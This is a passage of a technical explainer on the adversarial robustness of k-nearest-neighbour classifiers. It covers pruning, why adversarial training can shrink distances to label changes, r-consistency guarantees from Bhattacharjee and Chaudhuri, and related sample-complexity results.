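After pruning, the mean distances were mostly well below 0.3. On MNIST 1s and 7s, for example, the mean was 0.097. One reason is that test points don't coincide with training points. Another is that the classifier ranks neighbours by Euclidean distance, so the two-line proof covers Euclidean changes, and a Euclidean radius of 0.3 in 25 features guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.06.

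With k = 3, pruning raised the mean distance by factors of 1.13 to 3.31. Those figures come from the approximate attack, so they are less certain.

### Why adversarial training fails

Adversarial training for k-NN attacks every training point and adds the resulting inputs, correctly labelled, to the training set. It reduced the mean distance on eight of the nine data sets for 1-NN and on eight for 3-NN.

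Adding adversarial examples to the training set can shrink the distance to the nearest label change. If class A has a training point at 0 on a number line and class B has one at 2, the label changes at 1. Attacking the A point gives an input such as 1.01, which goes into the training set with label A. Attacking the B point gives 0.99, which goes in with label B. The labels now run A, B, A, B, and the label change nearest to 0 has moved from 1 to 0.495. Each new point gives its label to a small cell around it, but it lies right next to points of the other class. Pruning increases the distance by removing points where the classes meet.

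### Guarantees for large samples

Yang and colleagues did not prove that pruning followed by k-NN converges to the r-optimal classifier. In *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?*, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2020) prove this for two classes. They call a method r-consistent if, as the training set grows, its astuteness at any radius slightly below r gets arbitrarily close to the best possible astuteness at r, or exceeds it.

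If the classes are more than 2r apart, k-NN is r-consistent without pruning as long as k/n tends to 0 as n grows, so even k = 1 works. For all other data, pruning first gives the same guarantee under the same condition on k. Pruning therefore removes the need for the very large k that plain k-NN requires when labels mix.

Some classifiers are not robust even when the classes are well separated. A histogram classifier divides the space into boxes and takes a vote in each, with a default label for empty boxes. The gap between two classes consists of empty boxes, so a small step into the gap can change the label. On noise-free half-moon data, with ℓ∞ changes of 0.1, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri found that the astuteness of 1-NN rose towards 1 as the training set grew, while the histogram's went to 0.5. On noisy data, after pruning, astuteness was about 0.8 for 1-NN and 0.7 for the histogram.

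These guarantees don't specify how much data is enough. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) addresses this kind of question by studying the best achievable rates and how they relate to the geometry of the decision boundary. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) gives a general answer for a different problem, in which learners compete with the best rule in a fixed family of limited complexity. It proves that, in the worst case, robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up to constant factors. The result doesn't carry over directly to k-NN classifiers because they grow more complex with every training point. It does suggest that when 1-NN becomes more fragile with more data, the cause is the voting rule rather than robust learning in general.

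A defender can also keep all the training points and learn a different distance, as *Evolutionary Adaptive Metric Learning* does. Unlike pruning, learning a new distance can't help where the training data contain the same input with two different labels, because the distance between the two copies is zero under any measure.
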